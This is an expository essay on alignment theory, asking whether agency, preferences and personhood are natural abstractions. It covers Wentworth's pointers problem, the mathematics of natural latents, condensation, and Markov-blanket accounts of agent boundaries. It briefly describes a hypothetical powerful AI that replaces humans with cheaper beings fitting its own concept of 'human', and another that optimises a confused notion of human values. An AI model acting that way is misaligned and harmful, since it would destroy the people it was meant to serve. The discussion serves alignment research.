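# Whether agency, preference and personhood are natural abstractions

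## Why describing human values first requires describing humans

A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would form because it summarises what matters about a thing at a distance. The usual example is "tree". According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many everyday human concepts are of this kind, so a person, an alien and a machine-learning system looking at the same forest would all come to think in terms of trees. The hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, and its main proponent is the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research agenda, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on it.

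Someone who wants an AI system to promote human values has to make the phrase "human values" refer to something in the system's world-model, the internal picture of the world that it uses to make predictions. Alignment researchers call specifying this reference pointing. The system's value target is whatever it ends up promoting or respecting. If its world-model already contains the concept people have in mind, a few examples might be enough to point to it. If it doesn't, it isn't clear that any number would be.

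Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, asks whether our concept of a human being exists anywhere in an AI's ontology, meaning the set of concepts it thinks in. This question has to be answered before any question about human values, because the term "human values" itself refers to humans.

### The pointers problem

People value other people, forests and their own homes rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They infer these things from what they see and hear, so in a statistical model the things are latent variables, which the model contains but nobody observes directly. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from this fact and models a person as an idealised decision-maker who picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | do(a)], where X stands for the variables in the person's own world-model and u is the function that scores them. The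 person can only ever compute the expectation, but wants u itself to be high. For example, someone who hopes that a friend missing for ten years is living happily wants this to be true, even though they may never find out.

Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is happening where no photographer has reached, so the person ranks it level with a world without genocide. They rank worlds low when the mass graves have made the news, so the AI concludes that people dislike news of genocide rather than genocide itself. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead does not help much, because people cannot foresee most consequences, and some actions may not fit their world-model at all (Wentworth imagines premodern thinkers confronted with genetic engineering). Watching behaviour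 cannot fill the gap either, because people care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect, and none of their choices can reveal how much.

A harder case is somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. Ghosts don't exist, so nothing in the world corresponds to the variable this person's values are about. If an AI helping this person adopts their model of the world, it also adopts the model's mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the things the person cares about may not appear there. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, the variables in someone's head correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

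A reviewer of the post compared this difficulty to what De Blanc had earlier called an ontological crisis, in which a single agent replaces its picture of the world and has to work out what its old goals now refer to. The reviewer argued that people are learners, and their values never depended on one detailed model being right. Those values may instead attach to a coarse picture of the world, with every detailed hypothesis including a mapping back to that picture. This works formally, but it takes the mapping as given, and finding the mapping for real people is most of the problem.

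Wentworth is hopeful because some of these variables plainly match something in the world. An alien with a very different world-model could still notice that one tree gives information about other trees, because the repeating pattern is in the forest itself.

### From trees to humans to values

*Alignment By Default* (2020), the first statement of the case that AI systems might pick up human values while learning to predict, had already built an argument on this. Its example is a simulation of some people that tracks every molecule. In one sense the simulation contains all the information about their values, since it could predict anything they would ever say or do. But nobody could use it as a value target without knowing which arrangements of molecules amount to the values.

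The same goes for trees in a molecular model of a forest, yet real neural networks do locate trees. Researchers find that a single neuron, or a simple direction across a few neurons, responds to trees in networks with different designs and training data. Wentworth attributes this to noise. The exact position of a molecule in a trunk makes no usable difference to anything a hundred metres away, because the air and everything else in between wash out the signal. A small amount of information about the tree does survive at a distance, and a system with limited capacity does well to keep that and drop the rest. The concept is natural if this summary is much the same whichever distant place one chooses.

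He then extends the point to people. "Human" summarises what one human tells us about other humans far away, so it is natural in the same way as "tree". But values are a property of humans rather than things in their own right. He suggests that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, with values being one part of the summary of a human. He gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values, and said his largest doubt was about this step from things to their properties.

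Readers took this as a claim that human values are a natural abstraction, and Wentworth later corrected them. He is confident that the inputs to human values, the trees, cars and other people that humans care about, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary across cultures far more than the category "tree" does. The correction matters for how to read the 70 percent, which the original text applied to values.

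Naturalness could make a concept easier to point to, as one commenter on the post illustrates. Suppose a stranger who shares no language with you points at two power outlets in turn. You will assume they mean power outlets, not places to avoid touching with a screwdriver. Two examples are enough because you both already have the concept. Wentworth hoped that rough data about what people want could work the same way on a system that had already formed the right concept, though he gave that later stage only a 10 to 20 percent chance, and the whole route about 10 percent.

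### What the argument needs along the way

Describing human values takes more steps than describing a tree. A system has to identify the humans, treat them as agents (things whose behaviour is directed at goals), infer their preferences, and settle whose preferences count. Each step uses a concept that may or may not be a natural abstraction.

If "human" is not a natural abstraction, an AI could care about keeping humans around and still replace us. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) describes a powerful AI that does this because its concept of "humans" does not match ours. It replaces us with something that fits its concept and takes fewer resources to maintain, but that we would not call human. Wentworth calls this story oversimplified because it assumes that our concepts cannot be translated into the system's terms at all. More likely, the translation would be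 very long and would have to be exact. The story rests on the view that the internal concepts of AI systems will be alien to us where it counts, which he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically correct.

The step to agents has had less attention than it deserves. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the alignment podcast AXRP, Wentworth discusses the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims up a sugar gradient as though it wanted the sugar and had some idea where to find it. The working models of *E. coli* are simple dynamical systems with a few feedback loops, and nobody knows how to derive the cell's goals or its picture of the world from them. Humans pose the same problem on a much larger scale, and some writers deny that humans are agents in any strict sense. If agency is not a natural abstraction, an AI might predict people well as chemistry and find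 no agent that could have preferences. Or it might find goals at a level we did not intend, such as one brain circuit or a whole city.

Even if a system represents the agents correctly, it can still get their preferences wrong, as in the genocide example, by fixing on the reports and missing what they are about. Wentworth also concedes that we do not know what sort of mathematical object values are, so we might fail to recognise their representation in a network even if we were looking at it.

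The remaining question is who counts as a person. A mistake here would be the hardest to notice, because a system could agree with us about every healthy adult and still draw its own line among embryos, patients who will never wake, and copies of human minds running on computers. That line could be wrong if "person" is a natural abstraction, but otherwise it is as good as any other until somebody chooses one.

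### Natural for whom

The word "natural" often covers both the claim that any mind would form a concept and the weaker claim that any mind that studied humans would. The concept of an electron is a fair candidate for the stronger claim. The layout of letters on an English keyboard meets only the weaker one, because a mind that never encountered humans would not think of it, but one that spent a while predicting what typists do would soon learn it.

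The claim that any mind anywhere would form the same abstractions is hard to defend without restrictions. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that for any concept a system forms by observing a world, one could build another system that observes the same world through different senses and doesn't form that concept. A person born with much duller senses would lack many concepts that now seem obvious. One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* reached a milder conclusion, that the patterns a learner finds depend on both the world and the learner's built-in expectations, for example that patterns recur and that their parts lie close together. Human brains and image-recognition networks share some of these expectations, and neither has any use for the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", though both could represent it.

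Alignment needs only the weaker claim, because an AI system trained on human writing and used by humans will certainly study humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks even the weaker claim may fail for values. Commenting on Wentworth's 2024 post, he said he would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects much less overlap for concepts whose boundaries depend on the internal workings of the mind using them. "Easy to understand" is such a concept, because it depends on effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. He considers human values heavily reflective in this sense.

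Another commenter replied that predicting people means modelling what goes on inside them anyway. Treating humans as pursuing goals lets a system forecast their behaviour with little computation, so an efficient predictor should represent human values as a fairly explicit variable, without needing to share them. I think this is right, but it shows only that a system could have the concept of human values, not how closely its version would match ours.

 

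A complication from the same thread is that the values people proclaim differ from the ones they pursue, and a good predictor would benefit from a concept for each. The reviewer of *Alignment By Default* had drawn a similar contrast between two meanings of "human values". Any system trained on human language will learn the everyday concept, but that concept is a jumble of contradictions, and a system that maximised it might mostly produce displays of virtue. Human values as an ideal philosopher would understand them after long reflection are a better target, but the reviewer admitted that he would not recognise this concept from ten examples.

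### Too many concepts of the same thing

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, turned this into a general objection. He worries that there may be too many natural concepts close to human values, whereas the usual worry is that human values may not be natural. People have many vocabularies for talking about people, and more than one of them contains something called "human values". If naturalness is common enough for one of these concepts to qualify, similar concepts probably qualify too, and they may shade into each other with no gaps. The structure of the world would then narrow the choice a great deal without settling it, and anyone trying to specify one of these concepts would need examples careful enough to separate it from others that match it in nearly every case.

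Values and desires can be hard to tell apart, as a dispute in the comments on Wentworth's *What Is the Alignment Problem?* (2025) shows. Wentworth treats a person's values as what the brain infers to lie behind its own reward signals. A commenter objected that this describes desires. Someone who stays in bed past the alarm, and will now have to walk to work in the rain, desires the pillow but would deny that lying there accords with their values. In everyday use, the commenter argued, a value must also appeal to us when we picture ourselves acting on it. Wentworth answered that his model would include this self-reflection too, and that even scratching an itchy nose is a value, if a small one. The distinction affects what the commenter would accept from an AI. They would be content for it to stop the itch instead of scratching it, but not for it to deal with a wish for children by removing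 the wish.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a reply to Steiner, rests on the idea that naturalness comes in degrees. 

A concept is more natural when efficient learning algorithms favour it more strongly and when it appears more simply in efficient representations of the universe. AI systems will then tend to use the most natural version of "human values", so the many less natural versions matter less. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* also guesses that the most natural version would be a minimal model of what the various acceptable versions have in common.

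A commenter pointed out that, on this account, the concept a system learns differs from the values we want it to optimise, which seems to bring back the original obstacle. The reply, given without argument, was that optimising the minimal model would be safe enough to avoid an existential catastrophe. The ranking is plausible, but it orders concepts by how easy they are to learn, and nothing shows that an easier concept is more likely to be the one we meant. What people say they value may well be easier to learn than what they would endorse on reflection.

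Six years after Wentworth's first statement, the worked examples hardly address these questions. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the literature on natural latents, the mathematical version of the idea, for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely covering anything like friendship or goodness. It cites Steiner's and Yudkowsky's worries as background and proposes a broader list of test cases, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. The list includes dogs as beings with some agency, although their agency will not matter for a while.

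One comment on that post is relevant to the last step, deciding who is included. The commenter doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction, because rocking chairs, bar stools and airplane seats have little in common physically and are grouped together because one person can sit on them. A mind with no interest in sitting might never group them. "Person", in the sense of a being who counts, could be like "dog", with a cluster of features that any observer would find, or like "chair", a grouping that depends on what we do with its members.

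## A mathematical test for whether a concept is natural

It is hard to settle by intuition whether "person" is more like "dog" or more like "chair", because everyone who might judge already has all three concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) propose a test that uses only probabilities. They start from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two theories can make exactly the same predictions while positing quite different things. A simulation of someone's molecules and a theory of their goals might be such a pair.

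### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models give the same probabilities for two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, so that its value could be worked out from the value of his, even though she doesn't know which variable he uses.

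The theory measures uncertainty about a variable by its entropy, which is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to determine the variable's value. Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit before anyone looks and zero afterwards.

A hidden variable L mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know L:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

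A variable L mediates between two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, if neither set tells us anything more about the other once we know L. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the next roll from the last one. A variable is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if either set alone is enough to work it out, meaning that its conditional entropy given either set is zero or close to zero. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant over small patches of the bicycle's frame, since any patch shows it. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates between X₁ and X₂ and is redundant over them.

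The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Take two chunks of the gas some distance apart. Either chunk is enough to measure the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the chunks, because collisions between molecules scramble everything else. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the other. As in Wentworth's account of trees, temperature is the summary that survives at a distance, but here the conditions are exact.

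### Why only natural latents guarantee translation

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob's variable is a mediator and Alice's variable R is redundant. Because R is redundant, we can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always match. Because Bob's variable is a mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value, so the two results are independent too. Independent results can always match only if they have just one possible value, so Bob's variable determines R.

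A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in their labels.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker condition would give Alice her guarantee. Bob's hidden variable can be any mediator, including X₁ itself, since someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. By the same reasoning, it can be X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine it, which is what redundancy means. A concept that fails the test may still translate between two minds that happen to use similar models, but Alice can't count on it.

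Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. If Bob's variable mediates with a small error and Alice's is redundant with a small error, his determines hers to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She considers every bias of the coin equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These make up about 6 percent of cases, with about one bit of uncertainty in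 each.

### A constructed example: a person with two goals

The same arithmetic works for a person. In an invented example, someone is equally likely to have either of two goals, saving money or saving time. Each choice they make fits their goal with probability 0.9, independently of their other choices. Seeing one choice reduces an observer's uncertainty about the goal from one bit to 0.47 bits. If we saw only one choice a day, the theorem would guarantee translation only to within 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless for a one-bit variable.

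Ten choices leave about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the person's goal on average. If the person keeps the same goal for two days and makes ten choices on each, either day's choices reveal the goal almost completely, and the goal accounts for all of the correlation between the two days' choices, so it is nearly a natural latent. Any other hidden variable that accounts for this correlation must determine the goal to within about 0.006 bits, even in the model of an observer who has never thought in terms of goals.

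If the goal can change overnight, so that the second day's goal matches the first day's with probability only 0.8, then the second day's choices leave about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the first day's goal. The first day's goal still mediates between the two days' choices, because the days have no other connection, but it is no longer redundant. Alice could explain the person's behaviour by the first day's goal and Bob by the second day's. Their predictions would be identical, but neither could recover the other's variable with much confidence. A preference passes the test only if it lasts for the whole period the observations cover, and people's goals can change sooner than that.

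### One thing over time, or a kind over its members

The goal in this example belongs to one person, whereas "dog" covers many animals. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less formal essay on the same theory, treats the properties of an individual and those of a category as different latents over different observations. A wooden chair keeps its shape, so the geometry of its parts is the same today and next month, and that geometry is a natural latent for the chair over time. We can't learn the general properties of dogs from one dog, because it may have only three legs. The essay therefore uses large random sets of dogs, with a thousand or more in each. Every set gives about the same statistics, and the sets are roughly independent given those statistics. Whether a particular animal is a dog is a further latent, over that animal's features, since we could tell from its genome, face, fur or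 bark alone.

A preference is mainly a latent variable for one person over time. An AI that serves a particular person needs a variable for what consistently drives that person's choices, but it can have that variable while unsure of its value. Similarly, people use the concept of a dog without knowing the genome that dogs share, which would fill about 1.2 gigabytes.

"Agent" names a kind of system. A bacterium, a person and a company might each have a goal that passes the test over time, yet large samples of such systems might have no statistical pattern in common. "Person" needs both sorts of latent, because we have to recognise the same individual tomorrow and also know which beings belong to the kind, which is the subject of disputes about who counts as a person.

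It is not obvious how a natural latent within one object connects to a concept shared by many objects. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* starts from the redness of a marker and the redness of a car. Each may be a natural latent over the parts of its own object, but something further has to make them both instances of red. The essay proves a theorem prompted by this question but leaves the link between the theorem and the question for later. The same kind of question arises about what makes your goal and mine both preferences.

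Defining a kind by the statistics of its members also looks circular, because we must already know which animals are dogs to calculate the statistics of dogs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* answers that every clustering method has this circularity. A standard algorithm assigns points to clusters, recomputes the clusters, and repeats. It can settle on more than one answer, but usually there are only a few, and they are clearly distinct. A commenter on the essay objected that clustering requires choosing which features to compare, and someone who knows to compare genomes, fur and barks already knows a good deal about dogs. The essay's answer is that nearly any wide selection of features produces the same cluster. This is convincing for dogs, but for agents we cannot assume that grouping systems by behaviour and by internal mechanism would give the same result.

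Conventions can pass the test too. Humans choose their laws, but so many citizens, police officers and courts follow the same ones that an alien could recover them from almost any sizeable group. The alien could change those laws only by changing how all those people behave, not by interpreting its data differently. If a society has settled what counts as a person, an outside observer could learn this as a fact about that society, but a neighbouring society may have settled it differently.

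### Dividing up the observations

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to split what they see into X₁ and X₂. Whether a natural latent exists can depend on that split. Three flips of a biased coin, treated as three separate observations, have no natural latent. Redundancy requires that the latent can be read off any single flip, so it could hold at most one bit and would have to be equivalent to the first flip. But the other two flips don't reveal the first, and knowing the first doesn't make the others independent. If a thousand flips are split into two sets of 500, the bias is a natural latent, because either set gives a good estimate of it.

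How we split a system can also change which variable passes the test. For the person whose goal may change overnight, we can put the odd-numbered choices from both days in one set and the even-numbered choices in the other. Each set then has five choices from each day, which leave less than 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the pair of goals. The pair is therefore nearly a natural latent, although neither day's goal was one when we split the choices by day. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* predicts that most reasonable splits will agree, and for a gas they do. For people, the split is part of the frame, meaning the choices we make beforehand that affect whether a system counts as having goals.

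Some concepts don't show up in small parts. A commenter on the same essay noted that no single atom indicates whether it belongs to a dog or an elephant, and that in a precisely engineered machine the position of one arm may be compatible with both mining and travelling. The reply conceded that requiring redundancy over every small part is too strict for everyday concepts. It suggested looking for concepts that most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms would reveal, but admitted that the obvious version of this condition fails because contrived codes can satisfy it without the right structure. In the two-goal example, each choice was evidence by itself, but real goals may show only in combinations of actions. The present theorems would then apply only if we look at large enough stretches of behaviour.

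### When predictions only nearly match

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which a slight difference spoils the result. A communication channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and gives a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰ (roughly one in a quadrillion) to the output being unrelated noise. Bob's probabilities are reversed. The usual measure of the difference between their views is the expected evidence needed to move from one to the other, which here is only about 50 bits. For Alice, the message is very nearly a natural latent between input and output. For Bob, input and output share almost nothing, so an empty variable passes the test, and his latent differs from Alice's by a million bits.

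The essay considers several repairs, including a different measure of closeness. The most developed one uses only latents built by resampling each part of the data given the rest. With this restriction, Alice and Bob still disagree about how likely the values of their latents are, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. A later addition proves a general bound, but it gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

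Several commenters doubted that anything needed repair. One compared the case to a short paper whose decisive experiment may rightly lead neuroscientists to divide up the brain in a new way. Another thought a sensible observer would keep both hypotheses, with a separate latent for each. The example also depends on two people who are nearly certain of opposite things and have not yet looked at the input and output. Comparing the first hundred bits of each would bring them into agreement. Humans and an AI trained on human records are unlikely to disagree this much about ordinary behaviour, but they could about behaviour that neither has seen.

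### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, uses a set of concepts, whereas natural latents offer one shared variable. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a fixed list, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the equations should have their own notebook, tagged for both subjects. Otherwise the clerk fetches the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both. In the probabilistic version of the theory, the notebooks are hidden variables. The amount fetched can't fall below the entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this limit.

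Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must approximately correspond. In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) interprets this to mean that there is a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains, and that anyone who divides up the data well enough will find those concepts.

Demski lists several limits of the theory. Some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately, and the theory doesn't account for how much computation it takes to get answers from the notebooks. Somebody also has to supply the list of questions. Eisenstat avoids calling these questions observations, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a way of thinking about them. He thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective and would prefer an account of what different minds have in common. Demski says the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference,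 since it gives conditions under which one set of hidden variables is correct.

The theory also lacks realistic examples. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, works through one in which the hidden variables are the biases of dice and each observation combines a few rolls, and he asks for less artificial cases. He expects looser results where large and small patterns overlap. Suppose two people summarise a random walk by recording its position at a few moments and then filling in the positions between, but they choose different moments. Each entry in one record then depends on a few entries in the other, with no one-to-one match. Two careful descriptions of somebody's plans might be related in the same way, so that each could be recovered from the other although they share no single item. This would be a mild form of Steiner's worry about several versions of "human values"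 that shade into each other.

### Similar learners or a shared world

Wentworth and Lorell take it as established that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and engineers can merge separately trained neural networks. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports a few studies in which the internal representations of stronger AI models resembled each other more than those of weaker models did. A 2021 paper on computer vision called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. But this evidence doesn't explain why the models converge.

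*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, offers a more modest explanation than natural abstraction. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both have to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water but have no spine, look quite different. The essay proposes that concepts converge in the same way when learners face similar data and similar pressures. Natural latents would then be one source of convergence among others. We can't tell from the theorems which concepts a particular learner will use, or whether those concepts survive a change in its design or objective.

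Its main evidence comes from image classifiers. These agree with people about ordinary photographs, but changes that a person barely notices can make a classifier label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers on copies of an image at several resolutions. The changes needed to fool these classifiers made sense to people. For instance, an image of a cloud altered to be classified as a mountain gained a dark outline, and the white of the cloud became snow. The match with human concepts therefore depended on the training method as well as the photographs.

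This is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which applies only when predictions agree, because a classifier that reports a toaster no longer makes the same predictions we do. But it shows how easy it is to overestimate that agreement by checking only ordinary cases. An AI that searches for the outcome that best satisfies its concept of what people want will probably reach unusual cases.

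One commenter replied that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since any learner has to predict well and save time and memory. Another thought that natural abstraction also needs an objectively right way of measuring similarity. Colours that are close together in one coordinate system may be far apart in another, so clusters depend on the coordinates. A defender of the theory answered that it uses entropy, which does not change when we relabel the data. That is correct for relabelling within X₁ or within X₂, but moving observations from one set to the other can change the result, as it did for the person with two goals.

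The essay also includes guesses about which concepts aliens would share with us. Any aliens living under the same physics should develop arithmetic and the concept of approximate objects. Only those that also live at a similar scale and act in similar surroundings should develop something like our concept of an agent. Aliens would get the concepts of promises, money and smiles later still, after studying humans. The commenter who called the pressures universal guessed that different kinds of minds would not reliably reach the human concept of "good".

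## Where an agent ends and its surroundings begin

The example of the person with two goals assumed we knew which choices were that person's. But an observer who starts from molecules must draw a boundary between a system and its surroundings before asking whether the system is an agent. If two observers can draw the boundary in different places without either making a mistake, they may find different agents.

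### Markov blankets

The best-known mathematical tool for drawing such lines is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. The Markov blanket of a set of variables is a second set that mediates between the first and everything else, in the sense of the previous section, by screening them off from each other.

Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its arrows point to) and its co-parents (the other parents of its children). *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts Pearl's example of a house alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause motion, and motion or a power surge can set off the alarm. The alarm may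 lead two neighbours, Gloria and John, to phone the owner. John's tinnitus can also make him phone.

The blanket of "motion" is therefore the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, once we know the alarm sounded, learning whether there was a surge changes the probability of motion. Suppose that motion and a surge each occur on 10 percent of nights, independently, and that the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them occurs. On a night when the alarm sounds, the probability of motion is 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent. If we then learn that there was a surge, that probability drops back to 10 percent.

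The same recipe works for any set of variables, such as the cat and John's tinnitus taken together. The cat's child is motion, whose other parent is the burglar. The child of the tinnitus is John's call, whose other parent is the alarm. These four variables form a blanket around the cat and the tinnitus, with the surge and Gloria's call outside. Yet nobody would say that a cat and a neighbour's tinnitus make up one thing. The eight variables have 254 non-empty proper subsets, and every one has a blanket, although some blankets include all the remaining variables.

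Having a Markov blanket is no evidence that a set of variables is a natural unit. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee of translation requires both mediation and redundancy, but a blanket only has to satisfy mediation.

### Friston's primordial soup

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it* put Markov blankets to a more ambitious use, marking off living things from their environment. According to his free energy principle, living things persist by minimising variational free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly their observations fit their expectations.

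Bruineberg and colleagues describe the main simulation in Friston's paper. Particles drift in a fluid and affect each other through short-range forces, though a third of them cannot exert electrochemical force on the others. The particles settle into a blob. Friston then draws a network with an arrow wherever one particle affects another electrochemically, labels the eight most densely connected particles "internal", and finds their Markov blanket in the usual way. Blanket particles that receive arrows from external particles are labelled "sensory", and the rest "active". In the resulting picture, the blanket surrounds the internal particles like a cell membrane.

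The picture depends on several choices. Friston fixed the number eight beforehand and left the Newtonian forces out of the network, although the simulation included them. A different threshold for drawing an arrow would have changed the network. It is also unsurprising that the internal particles' neighbours surround them, since the forces are short-range and the blob is dense.

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this literature confuses a feature of the scientist's model with a feature of the world, as if contour lines on a map were objects on the hillside. Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. The spinal neurons that move the leg can be activated by a motor command from the patient's brain or by a tap from the doctor's hammer. The command and the hammer are therefore co-parents, which puts the hammer in the command's blanket. If we count the spinal neurons as internal too, the blanket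 includes another person's kick that would move the leg directly. Adding the tendon between the hammer and the neurons to the network would remove the hammer from the blanket, but then what the blanket contains depends on how much detail the modeller includes, and there is no natural place to stop adding detail short of the last ions to reach a nerve cell.

They conclude that blankets mark real boundaries only if we add philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning but see a continuum between blankets as modelling tools and blankets as features of the world. This view seems fair for cell membranes, but it doesn't help us choose between two networks for the same patient.

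### Errors in the derivation

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) checked the mathematics and found two definitions of a blanket in the literature. In the first, internal and external variables influence each other only through the sensory and active variables, which make up the blanket. In the second, internal and external variables are statistically independent in the long run, given the sensory and active ones. Neither definition implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, which has a single variable of each kind, the internal and external variables never affect each other directly, yet their figures imply a correlation of about 0.15 between the two, given the sensory and active variables. The correlation arises because earlier blanket states influenced both variables, and the present blanket state does not fully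 determine what those earlier states were.

They also examined Friston's claim that the internal states appear to hold accurate beliefs about the outside. Free energy has two parts:

F = −ln p(s, a, λ) + D(q ‖ p)

Here s, a and λ are the sensory, active and internal variables, q is the belief about the outside that λ encodes, and D measures how far q is from the correct probabilities p. The 2013 argument was that the system's motion forces D to zero. Biehl and colleagues show that a suitable q need not exist. When it does exist, the argument shows only that D stays constant as the internal and active variables change, and that constant can be arbitrarily large.

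Newer versions of the principle attach the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues say their critique does not refute these versions. But the blanket alone determines that most likely state, so they doubt that the inside of the system holds the belief. They leave open whether the general ideas are worth pursuing. Two proponents, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), reply to a related critique in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. They accept that earlier papers were ambiguous on one point but dispute the critics' reading of free energy and its minima.

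### Agents that move

Demski raised a different objection in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), using an argument he credits to Eisenstat. If each variable describes one small region of space at one moment, a blanket is a fixed set of regions. This works for an object that sits still or follows a predictable course, but not for a mouse that runs left or right depending on where a noise comes from. A set of regions that covers both routes contains a lot of empty floor, and a set that covers only one will sometimes miss the mouse. Nearly everything we might call an agent responds to stimuli in this way.

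Watching which way the mouse goes doesn't help, because a Markov blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone looks. Once we know the value of every variable, any set counts as a blanket. We could build a model with one variable for the mouse wherever it is, but then we would have to find the mouse before using the blanket.

Wentworth replied in the comments that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes inside and outside independent, including a complicated function of the physical state. The temperature of the mouse's skin, wherever the skin is, would qualify. Demski then added a note to the post saying his argument had needlessly assumed a neat relation between blankets and a causal model.

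The reply makes blankets possible for moving agents but does not show how to find them. Demski also pointed out that it loses some of the appeal of blankets, because arrows in a causal network distinguish a system's inputs from its outputs, whereas an arbitrary function of the physical state may not. One commenter suggested recovering this distinction by requiring that changes made to the coarse variables correspond to changes in the underlying physics.

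### Critch's boundaries

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had proposed a definition that includes inputs and outputs. He describes the boundary of a living system as an approximate directed Markov blanket. The definition starts from the complete state of the world at each moment, which depends only on the state just before it, and has four steps.

1. Divide the world's state into the interior of the system, which Critch calls its viscera (V), its boundary, and its environment (E). Together they must account for everything, without counting anything twice.
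2. Divide the boundary into a passive part (P), which the environment mostly controls, and an active part (A), which the viscera mostly control. These serve as the system's perceptions and actions.
3. Measure what leaks. Infiltration is the information that the environment now gives about the viscera and active boundary a moment later, beyond what V, A and P already give: I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ). Exfiltration is the corresponding leak from the viscera to the passive boundary and environment. Both are zero for a perfect boundary.
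4. Find a decision rule that predicts the next V and A from the current V, A and P. The system survives as long as its behaviour keeps this rule accurate, which includes keeping the boundary fairly intact.

The parts need not be regions of space, so the definition can apply to a running mouse. It also allows for degrees. Suppose the environment produces one random bit per step, and every tenth bit reaches the viscera without passing through P. Average infiltration is then 0.1 bits per step, while the maximum is one bit. Critch leaves open whether to use the average or the maximum, so observers who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether this system has a boundary.

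The measure also depends on what tends to happen. An unlocked safe in a building that no thief ever enters shows no infiltration, just like a locked one. To tell them apart, we have to ask what would happen if somebody tried to open them.

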